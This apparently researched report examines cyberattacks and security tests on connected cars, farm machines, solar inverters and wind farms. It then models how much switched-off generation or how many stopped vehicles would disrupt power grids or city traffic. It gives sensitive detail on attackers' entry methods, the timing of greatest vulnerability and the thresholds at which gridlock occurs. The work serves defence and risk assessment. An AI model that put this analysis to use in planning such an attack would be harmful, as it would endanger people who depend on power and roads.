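In June 2024, the American security researcher Sam Curry and three colleagues found that Kia's website for dealers did not properly check who was a dealer. From a car's number plate, they could look up the owner and, in about thirty seconds, add themselves to the owner's account without the owner noticing. They could then locate, unlock and start the car. The flaw affected millions of Kias built after 2013, including some whose owners had never subscribed to the connected service. Kia fixed it by August and told the researchers it had found no sign of abuse.

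Curry and another researcher, Shubham Shah, found a similar problem at Subaru in November 2024 and published it in January 2025. A weak password reset let them into an employee's account on an internal website. From there, they could look up nearly any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada or Japan, lock, unlock or start it, and see where it had been over the past year. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, but authorised employees could still look up customers' locations.

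Neither test showed that a stranger could stop cars on the road. The "stop" button in such apps normally turns off only an engine that the app has started, and somebody who started a Kia remotely would still have needed the key to drive it away. Neither team reported being able to change firmware. The immediate dangers were theft and stalking. One faulty website gave access to commands for millions of cars, which is the worrying part for a fleet.

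The tests on John Deere's systems are harder to interpret. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2021, a researcher known as Sick Codes described flaws he and his colleagues had found in Deere's online services, including the Operations Center, where farmers manage their machines and field data. He said the group could have done whatever it wanted there. Deere had fixed the flaws and denied that they had given anyone access to customer accounts or farm data. The group did not demonstrate a command reaching a tractor, so the dispute is mostly about data.

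A year later, Sick Codes showed the same conference a Deere cab display running the video game Doom. He had gained full control of the display, but only after months of work with the hardware on a bench. Deere replied that this had required taking a product apart and had put no customer's equipment at risk, which is a reasonable answer about remote attacks. Drivers also approve updates on this display, so the result is most useful to owners who want to repair their own tractors and to thieves who have already stolen one.

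### Poland, 29 December 2025

Before the attack in Poland, the known attacks on solar equipment were fairly mild. In 2024, intruders took over about 800 solar monitoring devices made by Contec in Japan, using a flaw that was already public. The same year, others got into monitoring dashboards for 22 clients of Ignitis, a Lithuanian energy company. pv magazine notes that neither group changed an inverter's firmware.

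On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

The attackers targeted the substations where the wind and solar farms connect to the grid and did not touch the turbines or solar panels. A controller in each substation sends measurements to the regional grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. The attackers broke these controllers, so the operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept producing electricity, which doesn't require that link.

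Every affected site had a firewall that also let staff log in remotely. Its login page was open to the internet and accepted a password without a second check, such as a code from a phone. It is uncertain exactly how the attackers got in, because they reset the firewalls before leaving and CERT Polska couldn't recover full logs. Some of the firewalls had known flaws in the past, in certain cases for long periods. Companies in the industry often use the same passwords at many sites, so one stolen password could have given access to several farms.

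Once inside, the attackers found devices that still had their factory-set passwords. Most farms used Hitachi controllers, and the attackers loaded these with corrupted firmware that made them restart endlessly. Hitachi had introduced a signature check that could have rejected the files, but some controllers had firmware too old to include it, and nobody had switched it on in the others. The check might have failed even if it had been on, because it had a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version.

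The attackers deleted the files on controllers from another company, Mikronika. At two sites they also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and disconnect the affected equipment. They gave smaller communication devices new passwords and unreachable network addresses, probably to slow the repair.

The corrupted Hitachi firmware was labelled with a version that none of the farms had used, so the attackers had probably obtained it elsewhere and prepared it in advance. They also seem to have automated part of the work, because the devices in each substation were damaged in order of network address, and if the attack on one device failed, the devices after it in that part of the network were left undamaged.

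Some operators' computers escaped damage because each had its own password instead of the supplier's standard one. The attackers tried to guess these passwords and failed.

CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. It is unclear why they didn't. They may have wanted only to cut communications, or not understood the farms well enough to do more. Losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time, according to analyses that CERT Polska cites.

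On the same day, the attackers tried to erase computers at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked them. Someone had been inside the plant's network as early as March, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that it was the same group. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, blamed groups linked to Russia's intelligence services.

### From a wind farm to a heating plant

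In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed that the attackers had also hit a smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the campaign as considerably more complex than it had first seemed.

The attackers reached the heating plant from one of the wind farms. The farm's substation had a mobile router on a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. This network was separate from the internet, but any device on it could contact any other. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) found that the attackers used the network to reach a controller at the plant that still had its default password. They then spent about a week exploring the plant's own network.

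At around seven in the morning on 29 December, a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment stopped. At about 7:30, staff began resetting the affected controllers and reloading their programs from saved copies. The attackers were still in the network and stayed there until after ten. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Unlike a house with a solar inverter, the plant had people on site and backups ready to load.

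The staff at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance at the time, and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew of other attacks that day, and the investigation took more than three months. A shutdown on an ordinary day might never have received such attention, so other attacks may still be mistaken for faults.

CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that reached industrial equipment through a private mobile network. It found that the unsafe configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. Vehicles and solar sites also use private mobile networks. If the devices on such a network can contact one another, an attacker who takes over one may be able to attack the rest without entering the maker's servers.

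### Locked accounts and dead alarms in Russia

Li Auto is a Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars, many of which reached Russia through unofficial importers. Each car has a master account, which lets the owner lock, start or heat the car from a phone and give other people access. In late October 2026, thieves began taking over some Russian owners' accounts. Antipov (2026), in *Кроссовер за миллионы превратился в тыкву*, reports that the cars' instrument displays went dark and their heating stopped. The thieves demanded 35,000 to 45,000 roubles to return an account. At least 20 owners were affected, and the number may be much higher.

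Reports differ on whether the cars still worked. Antipov writes that some drivers could not start the engine. The car magazine Za Rulem reports in *Li Auto взламывают в России?* that the cars could still start and drive, though with fewer multimedia functions. Both accounts could be right if the cars reacted differently or if some drivers had only their phone key with them. One driver whose phone key had failed started the car with the physical key and received a demand for 45,000 roubles ten minutes later.

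The word "brick" in the title of Cimpanu's podcast episode *Hackers brick Chinese EVs in Russia* (2026) is too strong, because there is no evidence that the thieves damaged the software in any car. They took over accounts and used the functions those accounts provided.

Nobody has established how they did it. In an earlier wave in summer 2025, thieves took over the Chinese phone numbers tied to the accounts, partly by using forged documents, and demanded 200,000 to 250,000 roubles. Many Russian owners get such a number from a service called eSender. After that wave, owners were advised to keep paying for their numbers, but this time some who had done so lost their accounts too.

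Alexander Rasskazov, co-founder of an owners' club, suggested that the thieves had guessed passwords, stolen login details or got them through workshops that owners had given their codes to. Za Rulem suggests more specifically that the thieves may have misused a service for re-registering used cars in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Li Auto's support staff in China mentioned the service and told some owners that their cars now belonged to other people. Misuse of the service would explain why the cars' screens went back to first-time setup, as they might after a sale, and why the thieves asked owners for a photograph of the QR code on the screen, which they needed to finish the transfer.

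By 3 November, some owners had sent documents to Li Auto in China but none had their account back, according to VPNLab's *Li Auto owners in Russia lose cars to account hijacks* (2026). The official distributor, Sinomach Auto, was still working on a way to check who the rightful owners were. It also promised to replace the Chinese phone numbers with email addresses, including for unofficially imported cars, but gave no date. In the meantime, a car was still usable with a working physical key.

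A less precise attack in the same country may have affected many more cars. On 26 January 2026, the servers of Delta, a Russian company that sells smart car alarms, went down. Owners couldn't unlock their cars or silence the alarms, and some couldn't start the engine. *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) cites reports that some engines failed while the cars were moving. Delta blamed a "large-scale external attack", and the disruption continued into the next day.

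It is unclear whether the attackers got into Delta's systems or only flooded its servers with traffic. If they only flooded the servers, they stopped cars without sending any commands, because the alarms depended on a server that no longer responded, and signature checks would not have prevented that. The number of cars affected is also unknown.

### Viasat and Texas

The largest comparable attack came on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. Attackers used a badly configured remote-access device to get into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands to tens of thousands of modems across Europe at once, overwriting part of the modems' memory so that the devices could no longer connect. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

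The attack was probably meant to disrupt communications in Ukraine, but it also cut the remote link to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany and elsewhere in central Europe. The turbines, made by the German company Enercon, had a combined capacity of 11 GW. They kept running in automatic mode, as the Polish farms did almost four years later. But Enercon could not monitor or reset them remotely, so a technician had to visit any turbine that stopped because of an ordinary fault. Viasat supplied about 30,000 replacement modems, and restoring the connections took weeks.

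The oldest case needed much less skill. In early 2010, customers of Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, found that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns went off in the middle of the night. The dealership had fitted its cars with devices that could disable them if a buyer missed payments. Police said a former employee, recently laid off, had logged in with a colleague's password and gone through the customer list. More than 100 of about 1,100 cars were affected before the dealership changed its passwords, about five days after the trouble began.

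For those five days, the dealership thought the cars had mechanical problems, much as staff at the Polish heating plant later blamed their contractors. Some owners missed work, and others had their cars towed. This petty act of revenge did not become dangerous because the devices could not stop a running engine.

### Tests and attacks compared

The table puts the tests first and then the attacks in order of date.

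| Case | Machines within reach or affected | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarman and Deye, test, 2024 | About 195 GW of solar | Flaws in the cloud platform | Access to accounts that could control inverters |
| Kia, test, 2024 | Millions of cars | Dealer website | Could locate, unlock and start cars |
| Subaru, test, 2024–2025 | Nearly all connected cars in three countries | Employee website | The same, plus a year of locations |
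| Siemens, Ingeteam and Fimer, test, 2026 | Tens of thousands of inverters, tens of GW | Flaws in the makers' products | Flaws described to the public |
| Texas, attack, 2010 | More than 100 cars | A colleague's password | Cars would not start |
| Viasat, attack, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems, 5,800 turbines | The operator's management network | Remote control lost, turbines kept running |
| Poland, attack, 2025 | At least 30 wind and solar farms | Remote login, factory-set passwords | Controllers ruined, generation continued |
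| Delta, attack, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Some cars would not unlock or start |
| Li Auto, attack, 2026 | At least 20 cars | Account takeover, method unknown | Accounts lost, some cars reportedly would not start |

Outsiders are known to have gained access to millions of vehicles, or to many gigawatts of inverters, only in tests. Among attacks with a known count, the most vehicles anyone has deliberately stopped is still the hundred or so in Texas. No outsider is confirmed to have switched off a large number of inverters.

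Part of this gap comes from how the figures are produced. Researchers test a flaw on one or two cars, then count every car the same website can reach. To affect a million cars, an attacker would have to send a million commands without the maker noticing and blocking them, and some would fail. The test figures are therefore upper limits. The attack figures are probably too low, because victims may not report an attack or may mistake it for a fault.

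Motive explains more of why attacks have been rare. A thief can get 45,000 roubles from one desperate driver without drawing much attention, while stopping a whole fleet would bring in the police of several countries. A state might prefer to keep its access secret until a war, and the Viasat attack came at the start of one. The small number of attacks so far is therefore a better guide to ordinary crime than to what would happen in a conflict. Finding the flaws took skilled people weeks or months, and AI systems can now do some of that work.

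The harm an attack did depended mostly on whether the machine could work without its remote link. Wind turbines lost contact in 2022 and again in 2025 but kept turning. The Russian cars needed permission from an account or a server to do ordinary things, so their owners noticed within minutes. A home inverter will normally run without the internet, unless it contains a check like the one that stopped Deye's inverters in 2024. Being able to run offline helps against an attacker who only cuts the link, but not against one who sends commands through it.

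No outsider is publicly known to have sent malicious firmware to cars, tractors or inverters through the maker's update system. In Poland the attackers installed firmware, but they loaded it directly onto each controller from inside the site's network. The Texas and Li Auto attackers used ordinary account functions. The Viasat attack comes closest, because the attackers used the company's own management network to send destructive commands to its modems. However, those modems only carried messages for the turbines.

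Attackers have already done this to office software. In 2020, the American company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had added hidden code to its network-management program before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, which carried a valid signature. The intruders wanted secrets and used the hidden code against only a small share of those customers. A group that wanted to cause damage could have used the same access to disable computers at all of them. An inverter maker's build server could be open to the same kind of attack, and a smaller company with less experience of hackers may not protect its server any better than SolarWinds did.

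## What happens to a power grid if many inverters switch off together?

Grid operators keep reserves because power stations sometimes fail without warning. A mass switch-off of inverters would be most dangerous if the lost power exceeded those reserves. How quickly the power is lost and where on the grid also matter.

### Frequency, inertia and reserves

A power grid stores almost no electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. The large generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants turn in step, and in Europe they produce alternating current that completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If customers use more power than the plants supply, the extra energy comes from the motion of the generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. The continental European grid has one frequency from Portugal to Turkey,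 so a meter in any wall socket shows whether the whole grid is in balance.

Inertia is the resistance of these heavy rotating machines to changes in speed. It slows the fall in frequency and gives the reserves time to respond, but it cannot replace lost power for long. Solar panels and ordinary inverters have no rotating mass, so they add no inertia.

ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the association of European transmission grid operators, describes two kinds of reserves that act in sequence. Containment reserves automatically raise their output, typically within 30 seconds, to stop the frequency falling. Restoration reserves then take over and bring it back towards 50 Hz, ideally within 15 minutes. The continental frequency should never be more than 0.8 Hz from normal, even briefly, and should settle within 0.2 Hz of it. It stayed within the 0.8 Hz limit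 throughout 2024 and 2025.

If the reserves aren't enough, relays in substations automatically cut off whole districts to keep power on for the rest. This load shedding starts when the frequency falls to a set level, which is 49 Hz in continental Europe, and the first step has to remove at least 5 percent of demand. Without load shedding, the frequency might keep falling until power stations disconnected to avoid damage. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia* (2023) counts any frequency outside 47.5 to 51.5 Hz as a blackout.

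### Losing 3 GW and losing 10 GW

For the first moments after a loss, before any reserve responds, a simple formula gives the speed of the fall:

rate of frequency change = lost power × 50 Hz ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

The stored energy is the energy of motion in all the rotating machines. It is measured here in gigawatt-seconds (GW·s); 1 GW·s is the energy that 1 GW delivers in one second. If the continental grid stores 1,500 GW·s, a loss of 3 GW lowers the frequency by 0.05 Hz each second (3 × 50 ÷ (2 × 1,500)), and a loss of 10 GW lowers it by about 0.17 Hz each second.

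The assumed stored energy of 1,500 GW·s is probably high. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives a projection for continental Europe in 2025 in which the stored energy divided by the generators' rated power is 2.5 to 4 seconds. If generators rated at 300 to 400 GW are running, the total stored energy is between 750 and 1,600 GW·s. At midday on a sunny day it is probably near the bottom of that range, because solar power has displaced many of the plants with rotating machines. The table therefore also shows both cases with half the stored energy.

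| Stored energy (GW·s) | Power lost (GW) | Initial fall (Hz per second) | Time to 49 Hz if no reserves responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3 | 0.05 | 20 seconds |
| 1,500 | 10 | 0.17 | 6 seconds |
| 750 | 3 | 0.10 | 10 seconds |
| 750 | 10 | 0.33 | 3 seconds |

Suppose 3 GW of solar output disappears and the containment reserves grow steadily to 3 GW over 30 seconds. The average shortfall in that time is 1.5 GW. With 1,500 GW·s of stored energy, the frequency falls by 0.75 Hz, to 49.25 Hz, and nobody loses power. With 750 GW·s, it falls to 49 Hz after about 13 seconds, and load shedding begins.

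This calculation seems too pessimistic. When two French nuclear plants disconnected at the same time in 2023, the grid lost 2.66 GW, but the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, according to DNV's study for SolarPower Europe. Many reserves respond within the first few seconds, and motors draw less power as they slow down. After a loss of 3 GW, the restoration reserves would most likely return the frequency to normal before most people noticed anything.

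Continental Europe's containment reserves could cover only about 3 GW of a 10 GW loss. If they delivered all 3 GW immediately, the remaining 7 GW shortfall would still lower the frequency to 49 Hz in about nine seconds, even with the higher stored energy. The relays would then start disconnecting customers. With demand at 300 GW, the first step would remove at least 15 GW of demand, more than the shortfall, so the frequency should stop falling. Roughly one customer in twenty would lose power.

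A sudden loss of 10 GW seems likely to cause load shedding, but a blackout across the whole continent would require another failure as well. If the frequency fell in proportion to the French event, it would drop by only 0.45 Hz. That is probably too small a drop, because the reserves that helped in 2023 would run out, although some plants can supply more than they have promised.

Load shedding, which disconnects customers to reduce demand, could make the shortage worse. On a sunny day, a district with many solar roofs may be sending power to the grid, so disconnecting it would reduce supply.

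The other is the network of power lines. If a region loses much of its solar output, power flows in from elsewhere and may overload the lines, which then disconnect and can split the grid. ENTSO-E lists five major splits in the twenty years before its 2023 report, all on heavily loaded grids carrying large amounts of power over long distances. In 2003, Italy lost its connections to its neighbours and was suddenly about 6.4 GW short. The whole country lost power, for three hours in some parts and more than ten in others. In 2006, the continental grid broke into three. Load shedding cut 17 GW of demand in the western part and affected 15 million people, but most of the grid kept running. A loss that the whole continental grid could absorb may therefore black out a part that is cut off from the rest.

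Losing all the inverters from one of the largest makers could remove more than 10 GW. If Huawei's fleet dropped 26 GW at noon in summer, the frequency would fall by 0.43 Hz per second with the higher stored energy and 0.87 Hz per second with the lower. The second rate is close to 1 Hz per second, the limit above which ENTSO-E thinks part of the grid may black out before load shedding can prevent it. ENTSO-E devised that limit for grids that have split, so it is only a rough guide to a mass switch-off. Inertia is also falling as inverters replace rotating machines. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II* (2025) proposes that by 2035 every country should keep at least 2 seconds of inertia for half of the year.

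### Four published thresholds

Articles about inverter security often say how many gigawatts would be enough to endanger Europe's grid. Their figures differ partly because they refer to different events.

| Figure | Source | What is supposed to happen | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | Grid operators' planning | The loss uses up the containment reserves | Two of the largest power plants failing together |
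| 3 GW | DNV for SolarPower Europe | "Significant implications" for the grid | Simulations whose details are confidential |
| 4.5 GW | Forescout | Frequency falls to 49 Hz and load shedding begins | Earlier research by others |
| 10 GW | Christoph Podewils of ESMC, quoted by DW | "Major disruptions" | No method given |

The first figure is the loss operators have prepared for, so a larger loss would not automatically cause a blackout. The French accident came close to that figure and did no harm.

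DNV's 3 GW figure has been more influential, but the study only weakly supports the claim many people draw from it, that switching off that much solar would black out Europe. DNV used ENTSO-E's own models of the grid, which is a strength, but left the scenarios, assumptions and detailed results out of the public version because they were sensitive. The public version also describes the European grid as "quite resilient" against sudden losses of generation. The scenarios that worried DNV most involved rapid changes in voltage.

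Forescout's 4.5 GW figure may have come from an estimate of reserves. Hui and colleagues describe an earlier study that took 4.5 GW as the containment reserve of all ENTSO-E's members, some of which are not on the continental grid. They criticise that study for leaving out inertia and treating the reserve as fixed. If Forescout used that number, it is the amount of lost generation that would use up the reserves, not the amount that would bring the frequency down to 49 Hz.

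Podewils may well be right that 10 GW is dangerous, as the formula also suggests. But ESMC has a commercial interest in the issue, and the article gives no calculation.

Forescout notes that 4.5 GW is less than 2 percent of Europe's roughly 270 GW of solar, but that much would be enough only if the inverters were running at full output. At half output, an attacker would need 9 GW of inverters, or 3.3 percent of the total, and at 10 percent output, 45 GW.

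### Simulations of smaller grids

The European figures leave out much of the detail that determines what happens. Hui and colleagues included more of it in a simulation of an unnamed Australian state. They used electricity-market data from October 2023 to September 2024 and the same formula for the fall in frequency, and also modelled how quickly each reserve could respond.

At 11 a.m. on 9 December 2023, the state was using 2.67 GW, of which rooftop solar supplied 1.93 GW. The operator had 0.22 GW of reserves to cover a shortage. In the simulation, a sudden loss of 0.24 GW, about 12 percent of the rooftop solar output, lowered the grid frequency in 4.4 seconds to 48.75 Hz, the level at which load shedding starts in Australia. With the same loss at 11 a.m. on 17 October, the frequency took 8.5 seconds to fall that far, mainly because more rotating machines were running.

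The loss of 0.24 GW was much smaller than the European thresholds, but it was 9 percent of the state's demand. The same share of a 300 GW demand in continental Europe would be 27 GW. Small grids are easier to disrupt, and an island or isolated region can't rely on support from neighbouring grids.

Hui and colleagues also found a more general weakness in the grid's reserves, which don't grow with solar output because the operator buys them to cover the failure of an ordinary power station. At the worst times, the reserves covered only 10 to 15 percent of what rooftop solar was producing. Those times were often around noon, when inertia was also low. They depend largely on the weather and the market, so Hui and colleagues could forecast them accurately from past data. An operator could use such forecasts to decide when to buy more reserves, but an attacker could also use them to decide when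 to switch off the inverters.

The results are estimates from a model that treats the whole grid as one rotating machine. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows precisely how much inertia customers' own motors add, and that an error in estimating it could change the results considerably. They also think attackers would have to plan carefully to do the grid serious harm, and might be detected while preparing.

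Two papers from 2026 examine whether the choice of inverters matters as much as their number. *Targeted Power System Frequency Attack via the Selection of Maliciously Controlled Inverters* is about finding the devices whose loss would disturb the frequency most, so that operators can protect those first. *From Caveman to COBA* compares how many devices it takes to overload a chosen power line when all receive the same command and when each receives one suited to its location. If location matters as much as both papers suggest, no single number of gigawatts can be the threshold for a whole grid.

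### Attacks on voltage

Frequency is the same across a grid, but voltage differs from place to place. It depends heavily on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many modern inverters can do both, which normally helps the grid.

Someone who controlled many inverters could disrupt the grid without switching any of them off. DNV's main concern is that a large number could change together from supplying reactive power to absorbing it, or the reverse. The voltage would swing quickly, and protective devices might disconnect larger generators nearby, which could start a cascading failure. Grids have equipment that corrects the voltage, but DNV couldn't say how far or how fast it would counteract such swings, and nobody can safely test this on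 a real grid.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was an accident, but it showed how far a voltage problem can spread. The official inquiry found that high voltage disconnected generators one after another, as each disconnection let the voltage rise further.

*Grid Trouble in Paradise* is the most detailed simulation of a voltage attack using real, exposed devices. Its researchers searched the Hawaiian island of Oahu and found 571 vulnerable solar devices that anyone could reach over the internet. They checked each one by hand and confirmed the solar panels on satellite images. The devices totaled 41.1 megawatts (MW), less than 4 percent of the 1,100 MW peak demand in the researchers' model of the island's grid.

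They then calculated the worst effect an attacker could have on each of the model's 37 nodes and 89 lines by using all of these devices. At 18 nodes, the voltage could fall more than 20 percent below normal, while the allowed drop is 10 percent. The lowest value was 27 percent below normal, which could damage motors. Six lines could carry up to 12 percent more than their rated current. Operators might have to disconnect such lines within minutes to prevent overheating.

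These results are upper limits because the calculation assumes an attacker who knows the grid perfectly and controls every exposed device at once. It also finds the worst case for each node and line separately, so 18 nodes could not all reach their worst voltage together. The network is a realistic but synthetic model, and the study covers only the voltage at which each node would settle, not second-to-second changes. If the attacker controlled less than 40 percent of the exposed capacity, no node fell below its voltage limit. Taking most of these devices off the public internet would therefore have prevented the worst results in the model.

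Altered settings could also do harm long after an attack. If an attacker reversed Hawaii's 2015 update, inverters would tolerate a narrower range of grid conditions before disconnecting, but there might be no visible change that day. Weeks later, a lightning strike could disconnect thousands of inverters at once, and operators might at first blame the storm.

### Repeated switching and bricked inverters

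Switching inverters back on can be as harmful as switching them off. If reserves replace 3 GW of lost inverter output and the inverters then all return at once, the grid has 3 GW too much until the reserves withdraw. In the Australian simulation, the sudden return of 0.19 GW at noon on 30 October 2023 raised the frequency to 52 Hz in less than six seconds. At that level, generators disconnect automatically.

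Repeating this would keep the reserves moving up and down and might eventually exhaust those that store only a little energy, such as batteries. If the repetition matched a frequency at which power naturally swings between distant parts of the grid, the swings could grow. DNV discussed this danger but didn't calculate it. Inverters normally wait after a disturbance and then raise their output gradually, which prevents rapid cycling. However, an attacker with enough access might be able to remove that behaviour, because it is a setting or part of the firmware.

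Attackers who brick a fleet of inverters, so that they no longer start, can't switch them on and off repeatedly, but they do make recovery slower. After an ordinary shutdown, the maker or the grid operator could restore the inverters remotely, perhaps within hours. If the firmware were damaged, someone might have to visit every home. For example, 10 GW of home inverters at 8 kW each is 1.25 million devices. If 10,000 technicians each repaired five a day, the work would take 25 days, assuming they had enough spare parts and clean software.

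Power would return before those 25 days were over. Once operators had replaced the missing power from other plants, the grid could run without those inverters, as it does every night. Electricity would cost more, and the grid would have less spare capacity if another plant failed. The loss would matter more after a wide blackout, because operators restart the grid piece by piece and need to know how every source will behave. They can do this much faster if they can draw power from a neighbouring grid that is still running. ENTSO-E therefore considers a blackout of the entire continental grid far more serious than any of the partial ones so far, and expects that a long one would become a national catastrophe in the affected areas within days.

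### Season, hour and speed

A mass switch-off would be most dangerous around midday in the sunnier months, especially at weekends, when factories use less power. In winter, solar output is low and more plants with rotating generators are usually running. The dangerous hours are predictable, so an attacker could wait for them.

The loss also has to be sudden. On a summer evening, Europe loses far more than 10 GW of solar power as the sun sets, but this takes hours and operators plan for it. A badly coordinated attack might be almost as manageable. If inverters received commands only when they contacted the maker's server every five minutes, a 10 GW loss would be spread over five minutes, at 2 GW a minute. Restoration reserves would have time to start before the containment reserves ran out. Commands sent over a permanent connection, or dormant code set to run at a fixed time, would remove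 that delay.

The attack in Poland is the best test of the more alarming claims, since CERT Polska judged that the grid would have stayed stable even if it had lost all 30 farms. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* cites an outside estimate that a broader attack could have removed more than 1 GW, and suggests that this might have led to cascading failures at a time of peak demand. It is hard to believe that a drop in frequency alone would have caused such failures, because Poland belongs to the continental grid, which was barely affected by a loss more than twice as large in 2023. A local voltage problem or an overloaded line would be a more plausible cause.

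However, CERT Polska's judgement covers 30 farms in one cold December, so it is weak evidence of what a maker with inverters on millions of roofs could do in June. Ryan Davidson, the DNV engineer who presented the study for SolarPower Europe, thought such a maker did have power over the grid but was very unlikely to use it. In PV Tech's *European solar cybersecurity needs superior implementation, says SolarPower Europe*, he called taking part in an attack "economic suicide" for a manufacturer and said China would risk serious political consequences. His argument rests on the motives of companies and governments in peacetime, so it would be less reassuring in a war, or if whoever controlled the inverters had no business to lose.

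## What happens if many vehicles or farm machines stop together?

No one has reported an attacker stopping a manufacturer's whole fleet of cars or tractors, so every figure for such an event is an estimate. The evidence comes from traffic simulations, robotaxis that stopped by accident and farm research on late planting.

The effect of many cars stopping together depends heavily on when it happens. Cars that stop in traffic block the road even for people whose cars still work. If the cars instead fail to start the next morning, most will be parked where they block nobody, but their owners will have no transport until someone repairs them.

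### Cars that stop in traffic

The best-known estimate is for Manhattan. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues simulated a three-lane road, stopped some of the cars at random and let the others try to steer around them. Traffic came to a complete halt in about 85 percent of the runs. That figure partly reflects the range of shares of cars they stopped, which went up to 100 percent.

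The result depended on how many cars had stopped on each kilometre of lane, and hardly at all on how many were still moving. A road closes when stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are so close together that nobody can weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set that distance at 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. On a two-lane road, the chance that any one pair of stopped cars, one in each lane, is that close is

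chance per pair = (s ÷ L) × (2 − s ÷ L)

where s is 14 metres and L is the length of the road. For a 1 km road this is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8 percent. If six cars stop in each lane, there are 36 such pairs, and the chance that at least one of them closes the road is 1 − 0.972³⁶, or about 64 percent. With a third lane and six more stopped cars, the chance falls to about 15 percent, because three cars now have to line up.

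The team then applied the formula to every street on a map of Manhattan. The street network broke into disconnected parts at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. That is about 10 percent of the cars that would fit on the streets bumper to bumper, or 30 percent of the cars there in medium traffic. Georgia Tech's press release about the study, *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), gives 20 percent for rush hour. According to the release, stopping 10 percent at rush hour would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. They would probably still get through, because in the model nearly all hospitals and fire stations stayed within reach until about 10 cars had stopped per kilometre of lane.

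Stopping 20 percent of the cars would strand about 50,000 at rush hour but only 2,500 at three in the morning, according to StateScoop's *Hackers could sow chaos by shutting down connected cars, researchers say*. With 2,500 stopped cars, the model city stayed connected, although in one run they blocked more than 70 percent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Fifty thousand is about twice the number of cars that received Jeep's faulty update across the United States.

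Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each account for around 10 percent of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that if all of one maker's cars stopped at rush hour, the chance of the city splitting into disconnected areas would be above 40 percent. If two makers' cars stopped, it would be above 95 percent. The press release's threshold of 20 percent suggests a smaller risk from a single maker, so the researchers probably assumed fuller streets in the paper. The paper's shares include older cars without a modem. If only half of a maker's cars were connected, about 5 percent of the traffic would stop, and the estimated chance of splitting the city would be below 10 percent.

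The model overstates the disruption in some ways, because its formula closes every one-lane street as soon as the attack begins, even if no car has stopped there, and doesn't allow for people pushing stopped cars aside. But it also leaves out jams that spill into neighbouring streets, which understates the disruption. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, thought that including these jams would significantly reduce the number of cars an attacker had to stop.

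Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, included this spillover in a model of Boston. Vivek used phone records of morning trips to work out the fastest route for each one, and almost 80 percent of the routes passed through 5 percent of the intersections. When the busiest intersections were blocked in the model, stopped cars filled half the city's road space within two to four hours.

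This calculation assumes that drivers keep setting out at the rush-hour rate and never choose another route. In reality, many would hear about the jam and stay at home. The attacker would also need to know where each car was before stopping it, though a maker whose cars report their positions would have that information. In the model, much of the jam builds up after the attack, so a quick public warning could prevent part of it.

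A few stopped cars disrupt a wide motorway less. In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues simulated a four-lane stretch of the M25, the motorway around London, on a weekday afternoon. They measured traffic on the 3 km behind the stopped cars over the following hour.

| Lanes blocked, out of four | Speed, as a share of normal | Traffic flow, as a share of normal |
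|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 percent | 100 percent |
| 2 | 67 percent | 94 percent |
| 3 | 44 percent | 59 percent |

The same study simulated a single car that braked hard in dense motorway traffic. Six cars behind it crashed, and the estimated chance that someone in the braking car would die was 66 percent. A car that only loses power would slow down more gently, as the Jeeps did. But if an attacker could apply the brakes, crashes in the first few seconds might be worse than the traffic jam, and neither city model includes them.

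Robotaxis have provided two small real examples. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

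The other stop followed a power cut that affected about 30 percent of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Robotaxis from the American company Waymo stalled at dead traffic lights and in traffic lanes, and the company's remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for help. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted more than 1,500 stalled cars. Gioino puts Waymo's fleet there at 800 to 1,000, so the count probably includes some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires.

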